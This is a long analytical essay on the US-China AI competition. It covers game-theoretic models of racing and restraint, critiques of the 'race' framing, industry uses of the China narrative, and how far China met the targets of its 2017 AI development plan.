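Complete ignorance reasonably described AI research in 2013, when nobody knew which methods would work. Developers can now test each other's released models, so the lower rows of the table probably describe the present better.

The result about leads partly supports Aschenbrenner's case for a comfortable margin. But teams in this model get their capability by luck and cannot work to increase it, so the model cannot show whether sprinting to build a lead first makes a country safer.

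Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that the warning about information depends on the original model's strong assumption that the team with the highest score is certain to win. Real research involves luck, so they added a number, m, for how decisive a small advantage is. If one state's score is 0.1 higher than the other's, it wins about 52% of the time when m is 1 and more than 99% of the time when m is 50.

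In the model, more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves a state's odds of winning. When states learn each other's capability, those far apart compete less, but those close together cut safety drastically. The second effect outweighs the first only when the race is highly decisive. Otherwise, it is safer for both states to know each other's capability than for each to know only its own.

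Not knowing how far a rival has got can be dangerous. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it could not tell how close Germany was to having one. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein as saying he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known the Germans would fail.

So whether openness about progress helps or harms depends on whether a few months' lead decides who wins. People who believe it does, as Aschenbrenner did, have the most reason to fear how each side would react to learning that the race is close. If luck and slow adoption matter more than a short lead, exaggerated fears about a rival are the greater problem.

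Emery-Xu and colleagues also relaxed the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The more the loser's carelessness matters, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each side's own precautions protect it less. This matters for AI because the country in second place would still have powerful models.

Narrowing the gap between rivals can either raise or lower the danger of a race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race over many rounds, in which states gradually learn more about a technology and decide each time whether to use it or wait until they understand it better. If hostility is moderate, or the trailing state has little chance of winning, that state does not gamble on using the technology early unless it catches up. A highly hostile state that is somewhat behind can win, but only by cutting corners. In the model, the shared risk falls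 if that state draws level.

That result complicates both camps' arguments. Keeping China slightly behind could be more dangerous than a tie or a very large lead, at least if Beijing regards an American victory as a catastrophe. Chip controls that produce a gap of a few months would create roughly the kind of dangerous rival described in the model, though the model does not define "somewhat behind" in months.

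### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

The two camps disagree largely about what a country would want to do if it knew the other would hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only out of fear that the other will. An agreement is much easier to sustain in a trust dilemma, because neither side wants to cheat if it trusts the other to comply.

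Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because even the winner faces war, loss of control and the end of its own political system. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine. With these payoffs, even far from perfect inspections could work.

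The low threshold comes from the numbers they chose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same kind of game by changing one payoff at a time, which makes it easier to see which assumptions matter. They begin with the speed camp's view, a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, a mutual race 2, racing alone 4 and being left behind 0. They first lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, but the game stays the same because racing alone still beats mutual restraint. Then they lower the value of racing alone to 3 because a decisive advantage is hard to get. Restraint and racing are now worth the same to a state that is certain its rival will hold back, but a state with any doubt should race.

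Only their last change produces a trust dilemma. They raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperating on safety and reducing military tension. Holding back is now the better choice if the chance that the rival will too is above one in three. They warn against putting much weight on the exact figures, and only the order of the payoffs determines which game it is. But their changes show that the danger of a mutual race makes restraint rational only if a state also believes that winning alone would be worse than a shared pause.

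In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad losing control has to be before that is true. In their model, each of two states can pause, which is completely safe, or race, which is faster but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. They chose 15% after looking at surveys of AI researchers. In a winner-takes-all contest, a safe victory is worth 1 and a rival's safe victory is worth 0. A catastrophe is worth −C, so C measures how much worse catastrophe is than defeat.

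For two evenly matched states with little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas in the paper's appendix give two thresholds for C. Below about 1.6, a state should race whatever its rival does. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, it should do whatever it expects its rival to do, which is the trust dilemma. Above 8.9, it should pause even if its rival races. When the winner gains less, both thresholds fall and a pause becomes easier to sustain.

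A state should race if it considers losing control of AI no worse than domination by its rival, which gives it a C of zero, and should stop if it considers human extinction many times worse than that domination. Armstrong and colleagues could not represent the second kind of state, because the worst outcome in their model is a disaster, and at maximum enmity a rival's victory is just as bad. This difference in values explains much of the debate, including why two people can agree about all the risks and still disagree about racing.

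When one state is ahead, Roussel and colleagues find another possible outcome, which they call Subversion. The leader pauses because it expects to win without taking risks, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. By their formulas, if the leader would win 88% of the time when both states make the same choice, Subversion occurs when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. This outcome is close to what the speed camp fears, although the model is meant to show that a moratorium can be rational.

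Roussel and colleagues believe that governments now take the harm from losing control of AI more seriously. They cite open letters, American opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and new AI safety institutes. Most of that evidence comes from America or its allies, so it reveals little about how Beijing weighs catastrophe against losing the race. In September 2026 Trump rejected a slowdown, which suggests that public concern can rise without changing how a president weighs those risks.

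RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, combines the two games in one model. According to Roussel and colleagues, the model includes what countries earn from AI before AGI arrives, what they believe about the costs, and when they expect AGI. The earnings matter because countries that paused would give them up whether or not AGI ever came. RAND's model therefore qualifies the simpler ones, because the same two countries could be in either game, depending on what they believe.

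All these models treat a country as one rational player. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president also has elections to win, which can make a short-term gain more attractive than a safer future. The models also assume that the race ends when one side wins, although the loser might still build its own superintelligence, with its own chance of disaster.

### If the other side races anyway

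Advocates of speed mainly reply that one country's restraint does not stop the other. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns against risks from AI, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, answered that a unilateral ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". He pointed to Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, who had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

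Katzke and Futerman give an example in which this reply looks reasonable. Suppose Washington believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the US does not, and that the two outcomes would be equally bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will build it, since 10% is less than 20%, even though doing so puts everyone's lives at a 10% risk.

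But both figures can change. A race would raise the 10%, because it leaves less time for safety, and American restraint might lower the 20%. If an agreement brought the chance of a Chinese project down to 5%, the same selfish government would hold back. Its choice therefore depends on how much America's decision affects China's.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. They think such certainty is unrealistic. If America races, Beijing is more likely to conclude that restraint on both sides is impossible and that it must race too, so a country's belief that a race is inevitable can cause one.

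This is a strong answer to the claim that a race is inevitable, but it does not show that restraint would work. Chinese companies would still have commercial reasons to build better models if the United States slowed down. A Chinese government that wanted superintelligence for its own purposes might treat an American pause as an opportunity, as the laggard does in the world of Subversion. Most advocates of caution therefore want an agreement that each side can check, or a way to deter either side from breaking away, instead of a pause by America alone.

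The size of the lead affects what agreement is possible. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the country that is behind gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In the model, when being first is very valuable, the pact prevents a race only if the lead is neither too small nor too large.

Some forms of caution do not require China to hold back. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods of controlling AI. Rendall and colleagues cite a Cold War precedent, in which the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Safer methods can backfire, because a state may respond by using a more powerful version of the technology than it would otherwise have risked. Stafford and colleagues find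 that this is less of a problem when hostility is high, since hostile states are already taking larger risks. By that reasoning, the United States has more to gain from sharing safety methods with China than their poor relations might suggest.

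## The view that "race" is the wrong description

Supporters of speed and advocates of caution both assume that there is a race, and they disagree about whether to run it. Some critics think "race" is the wrong word. Their three claims are that the competition has no finish line, that a country gains more power from using AI widely than from building the best model first, and that Americans with something to gain created the story of a race to superintelligence. A person can accept one claim and reject the others. For example, many people who stress the use of AI still believe in a race, but one to adopt AI widely.

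### No finish line

The White House's AI Action Plan compared the contest with China to the space race. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) reply in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the space race ended with the Moon landing, while rivals in military AI can keep adding capabilities forever. They think a country could win permanently only by using a temporary lead to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation until it submitted. Believers in a decisive strategic advantage describe much the same final step. Arbel and Tokson argue that officials who want this should defend it in public instead of hiding it behind talk of winning a race.

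They also argue that a leader in AI helps its followers advance, because its knowledge spreads to them. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's open model Llama, and Meta reportedly set up teams of engineers to work out DeepSeek's methods. Followers also gain knowledge by copying and spying, in addition to what companies give away.

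A company can reveal something useful to its rivals even if it publishes nothing. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering. Researchers had long suspected that using more computing power at that stage would give models new abilities. OpenAI kept its methods quiet, but competitors could see from the release that the idea worked on a large scale, so they knew where to put their effort. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. This is Arbel and Tokson's best example, though DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, in which case it learned less from o1 than the timing suggests.

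Some technologies do not leak like this. Arbel and Tokson name stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on chips. Countries have kept leads in both for decades because a follower needs factories, huge investment and skills that workers learn only by practice. AI ideas spread more easily, through papers, public access to models and researchers who change jobs. But AI also depends on advanced chips, so part of an AI lead is durable. Arbel and Tokson accept this and suggest that a lasting American lead would come from chip design, lithography, data centres and electricity. Their argument is therefore much stronger against rushing out a new model than against export controls.

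They find the economic case for racing weaker still. AI products have few of the network effects that protect the first company in a market by making its product more useful as more people join. Many customers switch between models according to price and convenience. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) also called the American lead largely meaningless because innovations spread so fast, and described the race as "a convenient fiction that marshals money and minds". It predicted that America and its allies would never simply switch to Chinese suppliers. That prediction looks weaker now that some American companies quietly run Chinese open models to save money.

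If Arbel and Tokson are right, the government can treat AI as it treats medicines or cars, weighing the value of leading the industry against the harm its products may do. But a supporter of speed can agree that knowledge leaks and answer that American companies should guard their work better. Even a constant four-month lead also matters a great deal if something decisive can happen in that time.

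### When AI does the research

The main reply to Arbel and Tokson is that AI could create a finish line by taking over AI research. Amadori and colleagues describe the view that the country with the best systems would then improve them fastest, so any lead would keep growing.

Arbel and Tokson answer that this argument holds only if self-improvement brings exponential growth. They expect diminishing returns, as with most technologies, and shortages of hardware, industrial capacity and power. In their view, a follower would catch up soon after its own systems began to improve themselves.

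The advantage a six-month lead brings depends on how capability grows. If capability doubles every month, the lead makes American systems 64 times as capable, but only for as long as the doubling continues. If capability instead rises from zero by the same amount each month, the same lead makes American systems twice as capable after one year but only 11% more capable after five. If each doubling took less time than the one before, the American advantage would keep growing until something, such as a shortage of chips, stopped it.

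Even a temporary advantage could become permanent if the leader used it to stop the follower. A sceptical commentary published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, allows for this. It argues that if American laboratories reached superintelligence, Chinese ones would probably follow closely, and that America would probably keep its monopoly no better than it did with the atomic bomb, unless its advantage were immediately decisive.

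The Cambridge professor Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably the best-known critic of the race description, but in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he also calls it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader hold its advantage indefinitely. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of AI self-improvement may already be visible, since AI coding agents now do a crucial part of AI engineering. The examples of leakage come mostly from years when people did nearly all the research, which makes them a less reliable guide to what happens once AI does it.

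### Using AI or inventing it

Other critics accept that the two countries are competing but think Washington is competing over the wrong thing. In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, an article for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, Klaassen and McDonald (2026) argue that power will go to the country that puts AI to work across its economy. They draw on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. In their account, Ding argues that spreading a technology widely usually brings larger returns than chasing ever smaller improvements in performance. A factory or hospital can gain a lot from a model slightly behind the frontier if it fits the model into its daily work.

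Klaassen and McDonald think China may be years ahead at putting AI to use. It uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined, has 18 fully automated port terminals with 27 more under construction, and has DeepSeek's models in 260 hospitals. In a 2025 survey, 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. Klaassen and McDonald think trust matters because workers and customers resist technology they consider unsafe. They conclude that outside testing and protection for workers would help the West compete, whereas most others in the debate treat safety as a handicap.

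They collected these figures from surveys and other people's reports, and some are weak evidence. Many industrial robots, for example, do not use anything like a frontier model. Klaassen and McDonald say that only 40% of American and European firms have built AI into their work, but give no equivalent figure for Chinese firms. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research company Rhodium Group, rates China as dominant in connected devices, but the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in digital applications and services. China may well lead in factories and ports while America and its allies lead in software.

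Another objection, published in Asia Times, is that somebody still has to invent what everyone else adopts. That is true, but the inventor and the adopter can be different countries. If knowledge leaks as quickly as Arbel and Tokson believe, a country can let its rival pay for the breakthroughs and concentrate on using them.

The diffusion argument depends most on the assumption that a nearly-best model is nearly as useful as the best one. This assumption is reasonable for a hospital that wants help reading scans, but Klaassen and McDonald themselves allow that small improvements could be decisive in some military uses. The assumption would also fail if the best model sped up research so much that second-best systems fell far behind within months.

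Some people take a position in between, accepting the word "race" but saying there are several. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races with China and argue that reaching the frontier first is not enough to win.

### Who promoted the story

In "The most dangerous fiction", which first circulated in 2025 and is now a book chapter, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He adds that many of them stand to gain through investments or looser regulation.

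He and three co-authors, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, then traced how the technology industry used the story in *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026). Liu told much of that history for Transformer, using newspaper advertisements, congressional testimony, company submissions and earlier press reports. These are some of the main episodes:

| Year | Who | Claim about China | What they wanted |
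|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, to US intelligence officials | It had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, to the Senate | Its companies would overtake America's if the US restricted work such as facial recognition | Lighter regulation |
| 2021 | The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google | Its plans and progress should worry all Americans | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
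| 2024 | A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | It would take the lead if California passed SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests | Defeat of the bill |
| 2025 | OpenAI, in its comments on the AI Action Plan | Its "autocratic" AI was the alternative to American AI | Faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules |
| 2025 | The American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta | It would "surge ahead" if states passed their own AI laws | No patchwork of state laws |

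Zuckerberg was testifying after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 comments and brought it into every proposal. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

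The episodes are well documented, but Liu and her colleagues chose them as illustrations. The episodes don't show how often companies used other arguments, or how many politicians changed their minds because of this one. The main works also have overlapping authors, and Liu and Hashim both work with Transformer. These works should therefore count as one body of research rather than several independent findings.

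Other researchers give the accusation some support. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, identifies "AI nationalism" as a recurring theme, meaning the belief that American companies promote the country's values and interests by building AI. He and Heeks reviewed academic and policy writing about an "AI cold war". They found critics who think the idea helps technology companies and defence contractors, but also that government officials and policy commentators largely drive it by treating AI as a security matter.

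Companies were not the only ones responsible. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo traces American chip controls to Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and to researchers who wanted to limit dangerous AI by limiting compute. Many of those researchers worried more about catastrophe than profit. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with such risks, funded a think tank whose former staff helped design the controls. Transformer, which is critical of this network, discloses that the foundation is also its main funder.

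The companies also disagree about policy. Both Anthropic and Nvidia mention China, Anthropic when it asks for tighter chip controls and Nvidia when it asks for looser ones. This disagreement makes a coordinated deception unlikely, but it suggests that companies can use "we must beat China" to support almost any request. That is a good reason not to treat it as an argument for any particular one.

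An argument can also be true even if it benefits the person making it. Self-interest matters most when listeners cannot check a claim, as with Altman's report of a secret Chinese project. One official who looked into it concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch". Claims about public Chinese documents or published models are easier to check, so the speaker's motive matters much less.

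In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, written for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue that the race to AGI is between American companies that use China as a justification. They read Chinese policy documents and party journals and found an emphasis on economic development, with no national target for AGI. If they are right, Washington could slow much of that race through domestic law, without Beijing's agreement.

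The evidence cited by critics of the "race" description still shows China competing in AI. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was "a strategic technology" and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. In the same speech he warned of "unprecedented risks". He was describing a serious technological contest, though not necessarily one for superintelligence.

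### Beijing's version

Chinese state media also reject the race metaphor. Days after the Washington summit, the state magazine Beijing Review published Edemilson Paraná's essay *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026). Paraná argues that the word "race" is "not politically neutral" because American companies use it to win investment and avoid rules. He accepts that the rivalry is real, but he thinks American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and that each Chinese advance then persuades Washington to add more. By his account, Xi and Trump agreed at the summit that their countries should build on their strengths "rather than guard against each other".

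Beijing has good reasons to prefer the view that there is no race. Washington justifies its chip controls mainly by the need to stay ahead, so if there is no race, the case for keeping advanced chips from China is much weaker. China has less compute, so it also gains if the United States relaxes its efforts. And if American fears are driving the rivalry, Washington is responsible for ending it.

Chinese state media sometimes have a fair point. In August 2026 China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) complained that Americans were blaming China, without evidence, for local opposition to data centres. Fox News had apologised on air after one of its guests alleged that Chinese money was funding protest groups in Utah. But anyone who dismisses Silicon Valley's claims because of its motives has to dismiss Beijing's claims for the same reason, and neither side's motives show whether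 China is racing.

### How believing in a race can start one

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that belief in a race can cause one, because each side treats the other's preparations as proof that its fears were right. Arbel and Tokson call this a "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. These warnings create a difficulty for the critics, since "race" could become the right description even if it is wrong now. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) records that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that the story of a race could be dangerous in itself.

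Rendall and colleagues think the process is still incomplete. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed it was in a race for survival would be unlikely to do that. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted.

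There are some signs of this. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American controls lead China to look for its own leverage, possibly over Taiwan. Amadori and colleagues cite reports that China has warned its leading AI figures not to travel to the United States. Sacks was in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out, and a Chinese participant at a meeting there said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

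One remark at a meeting is weak evidence about a government, but it shows how American rhetoric could weaken the people in China most likely to support restraint. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that only one country was racing could therefore be true of 2025 but false a few years later. By then, telling Washington that the race began as a fiction would help little unless Beijing could also be persuaded to stop.

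## What China set out to do by 2025, and what it did

Whether China is in a race that it could call off depends on its aims. Its best-known statement of them is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 plan), which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. The English text is in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by four specialists in Chinese technology policy.

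Both sides of the American debate can find support in the State Council's plan. The council wanted to build a "first-mover advantage" in AI, which it described as a new focus of international competition. But it also told officials to minimise the risks and keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable", and it listed job disruption and loss of privacy among the dangers. It admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

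The plan has three steps:

| | By 2020 | By 2025 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of AI | In step with the most advanced countries | Some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | Theories, technologies and applications at world-leading levels, with China the world's main centre of AI innovation |
| Core AI industry | Above 150 billion yuan | Above 400 billion yuan | Above 1 trillion yuan |
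| Related industries | Above 1 trillion yuan | Above 5 trillion yuan | Above 10 trillion yuan |
| Rules | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas | First laws, ethical norms and policy systems, and an ability to assess and control AI security | More complete laws, norms and policies |

The State Council's goals for 2025 also included major breakthroughs in basic theory and making AI the main driver of industrial upgrading and economic transformation. Both are harder to measure. Superintelligence is not among the targets for any of the three years.

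### How foreign analysts read the 2017 plan

*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) came out twelve days after the plan and offered three different readings of it. Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre wrote that the plan was "not a moonshot", because a moonshot has one clear goal and this was more like a child's list for Santa. He thought some passages were there only to keep rival parts of the bureaucracy happy. He also thought that China's leaders cared most about problems at home, such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country, and that it was a mistake to see the plan merely as a bid for world domination.

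The two American readings differed. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster expected private companies to matter more than government planners. Elsa Kania took China's international ambitions more seriously. She saw a detailed programme with substantial funding, including for military uses, and thought China might overtake the United States.

*Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, gives a less alarmed view. It treats the plan as old-fashioned central planning, in which science ministry officials could hold back innovation by adding another layer of bureaucracy. But the alarmed view was influential in Washington, where the National Security Commission on AI took a similar view in 2021.

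Triolo and Goodrich (2018) pointed out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. Some of the success described below would therefore probably have happened without the plan.

### What China had achieved by the end of 2025

| Target for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| Major breakthroughs in basic theory | No agreed test, and doubtful |
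| Some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | Met, though the target was easy |
| AI as the main driver of industrial upgrading | No agreed test, and probably missed |
| Core industry above 400 billion yuan | Met about three times over |
| Related industries above 5 trillion yuan | Cannot be scored |
| First laws and ethical norms | Met, mostly through regulations |
| Ability to assess and control AI security | Assessment exists; control is unproven |

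China's industry minister, Li Lecheng, put the country's core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $174 billion) in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). It had passed 900 billion yuan in 2024, according to the Hangzhou government's *China's core AI industry poised to surpass 1 tln yuan this year* (2025). On these figures, China passed its 2025 target and, five years early, its 2030 target.

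The figure matches an estimate by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under Li's ministry. Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) gives CAICT's breakdown. Applications made up 55% of the total, foundations such as computing infrastructure 38%, and models and the software frameworks for building them 7%. The applications share may be inflated if officials counted any product with a bit of AI in it, but the other two categories alone come to about 540 billion yuan, which is above the target.

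But the exact number deserves little weight, because the definition is loose. Another institute attached to the same ministry put the "AI core sector" at 4.77 trillion yuan in 2025, four times as much, as Ma reported in *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030* (2026).

The Chinese statisticians Zhu, Geng and He (2026) help to explain such gaps in *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry*. They note that AI has no agreed definition, in China or abroad. Their own definition of the core industry includes chip manufacturing, basic software and data services, and they count e-books, online music, films and games as data services. To find companies outside the listed industries, they search business descriptions for 110 keywords, including "blockchain" and "computer programming", and ask officials to confirm the matches.

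This method, applied to one Chinese region, showed that revenue rose 11.6% in 2024 while profits fell 2.1%. CAICT had reported growth of 24% for the whole country that year. One region cannot show that the national figure is wrong, but the gap suggests that reported growth depends partly on who measures it.

The target for related industries has no score because China doesn't yet measure them. Zhu and colleagues want to measure the core industry first and add the industries that apply AI "when conditions mature". The nearest official statistic is the value added by the core industries of the whole digital economy, which was 14.1 trillion yuan in 2024, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Value Added of China's Core Industries of the Digital Economy* (2025). Much of that has nothing to do with AI.

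The target of bringing "some technologies and applications" to a world-leading level was easy to meet. The State Council wrote in 2017 that China already led the world in voice and image recognition, so by its own account it had met the target when it set it. By 2025 there was better evidence that China had met it, including DeepSeek's R1 and, according to Li, first place in the world for downloads of open models. Download counts slightly overstate China's position, because the best American models can't be downloaded. Shen (2026), in *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued*, reported experts' view that China was ahead in everyday applications, while its newest models trailed closely behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

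China's claim to major theoretical breakthroughs is much weaker. Both the transformer and the first model designed to reason at length were American. The State Council's research priorities in 2017 included swarm intelligence, brain-inspired intelligence and the blending of human and machine intelligence, none of which produced the current wave of models. In 2026 the government was still calling for faster breakthroughs in fundamental theory.

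On the available evidence, AI had also not become the main driver of China's economic transformation. Li said that more than 30% of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI by the end of 2025. Most had not, and adoption can mean anything from installing one inspection camera to redesigning a production line.

But use is growing very fast. Chinese models handled just over 1 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) a day at the start of 2025 and 100 trillion by the end of the year, according to the Fujian government (2026). By March 2026 the figure was 140 trillion. These figures don't measure what people and companies gain from using AI.

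The government's own view of the economy also suggests that AI is not yet driving the transformation set out in the target. In its 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, the government describes demand as "sluggish" and the move to new sources of growth as "formidable" (EUCLERA, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*).

### The rules in force

China adopted binding rules for AI earlier than most countries. A national committee published ethical norms in 2021. Since March 2022, companies have had to give the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, details of recommendation algorithms that can sway public opinion. Rules on synthetic images, voices and video took effect in January 2023.

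Interim measures for generative AI followed in August 2023. Before a company offers the public a service that could influence opinion, it must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm. It is also responsible for keeping out content that the government bans, such as calls to overthrow the state. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content.

China therefore met its target for first rules and norms, but it did so with regulations for particular uses and had no general AI law. In August 2025 the State Council was still asking officials to "advance legislative work" on AI, according to *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

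The target for assessing and controlling "AI security" is harder to judge, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, as CSET explains. The State Council may have meant control over the AI content that reaches the public, for which China has a working system, or the ability to stop a very capable model from doing harm, for which there is little evidence either way. The 2023 measures do not apply to models that a company does not offer to the public in China, so a laboratory could train and use a dangerous system internally without going through this process. Few leading Chinese developers publish safety test results.

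In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the Five-Year Plan, Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, describes the approach as "trigger-based regulation". Regulators let companies move first and step in quickly when a concrete problem appears. When a new technology needs legal permission to operate, they also set up trial zones. Zhang credits this with the spread of robotaxis to more than 20 Chinese cities, compared with six in the United States.

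Waiting for a visible problem before acting works for technologies whose early failures are small, but it would work poorly for a system that its developers could no longer stop, if such a system is possible. This objection also applies to the United States, where the federal government has mostly relied on voluntary commitments.

### Made in China 2025 and the problem of chips

People often confuse the 2017 plan with Made in China 2025, because both had targets for 2025. Made in China 2025 is a broader industrial plan, which the State Council issued in 2015 for fields such as aircraft, ships, medical devices and electric vehicles. Its best-known goal was for China to get 40% of its core components and key materials from domestic sources by 2020, and 70% by 2025.

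The two plans overlap on chips. In December 2017 the industry ministry published a three-year programme to carry out both plans (available in DigiChina's *Translation*, 2018). The ministry wanted Chinese companies to develop data-centre AI chips capable of 128 trillion calculations a second by 2020, and more than 1 trillion per watt. It also wanted wide commercial use of AI chips in phones, vehicles, security systems and homes.

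China now makes AI chips in large numbers. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management told DigiChina that Alibaba's cloud business had shipped hundreds of thousands of its own chips. He also said that Zhipu had adapted its models to run on chips from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese designer. In September 2026 Alibaba announced the Zhenwu V900, which it called China's most powerful AI chip and three times as fast as its predecessor (Chan 2026, *China's Alibaba unveils new powerful chip and ambitious AI model plans*).

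But China still depends on foreign chip technology. In its 2026 Five-Year Plan, the government demands "decisive breakthroughs" in integrated circuits and "extraordinary measures" to get them, according to Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*. Klaassen and McDonald, who are otherwise impressed by China's position, also call semiconductors its main constraint.

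Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, thinks state money can do little to shorten the years of engineering that an advanced chip factory needs. She therefore expects the government to concentrate on using existing chips better. CAICT puts China's cloud utilisation rate at about 28%, compared with roughly 60% in the United States. Many state companies and government offices run their own small data centres, which compete for the same scarce chips. The government wants to move this work to large cloud companies and to connect data centres in a national network that can send jobs to wherever there is spare capacity.

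### AI Plus and the 15th Five-Year Plan

The State Council set new AI goals in August 2025, before the 2025 deadline had passed. Its "AI Plus" initiative aims to apply AI in six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government, and international cooperation. Kong and Li (2026), in *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"*, trace the idea to the government's 2024 work report and see it as the point when AI went from supporting the digital economy to driving China's modernisation as a whole.

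China's main goals are for adoption of "new generation" smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035, China aims to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy" and society.

The State Council did not say whether the 70% refers to people, households or companies. Its list of smart devices includes AI-powered phones, cars, wearables and home appliances, so China might reach the target largely because people replace their old phones. According to Trivium China, the government is including such devices in its subsidies for consumer goods. China could reach the target this way and still get very little extra output from AI.

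A separate initiative for factories has more specific goals. CSET's full text of the *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* includes goals of selecting 1,000 benchmark companies and making deep use of three to five general-purpose models in manufacturing. A government that wanted one national champion to reach superintelligence would have less reason to spread its factories across several models.

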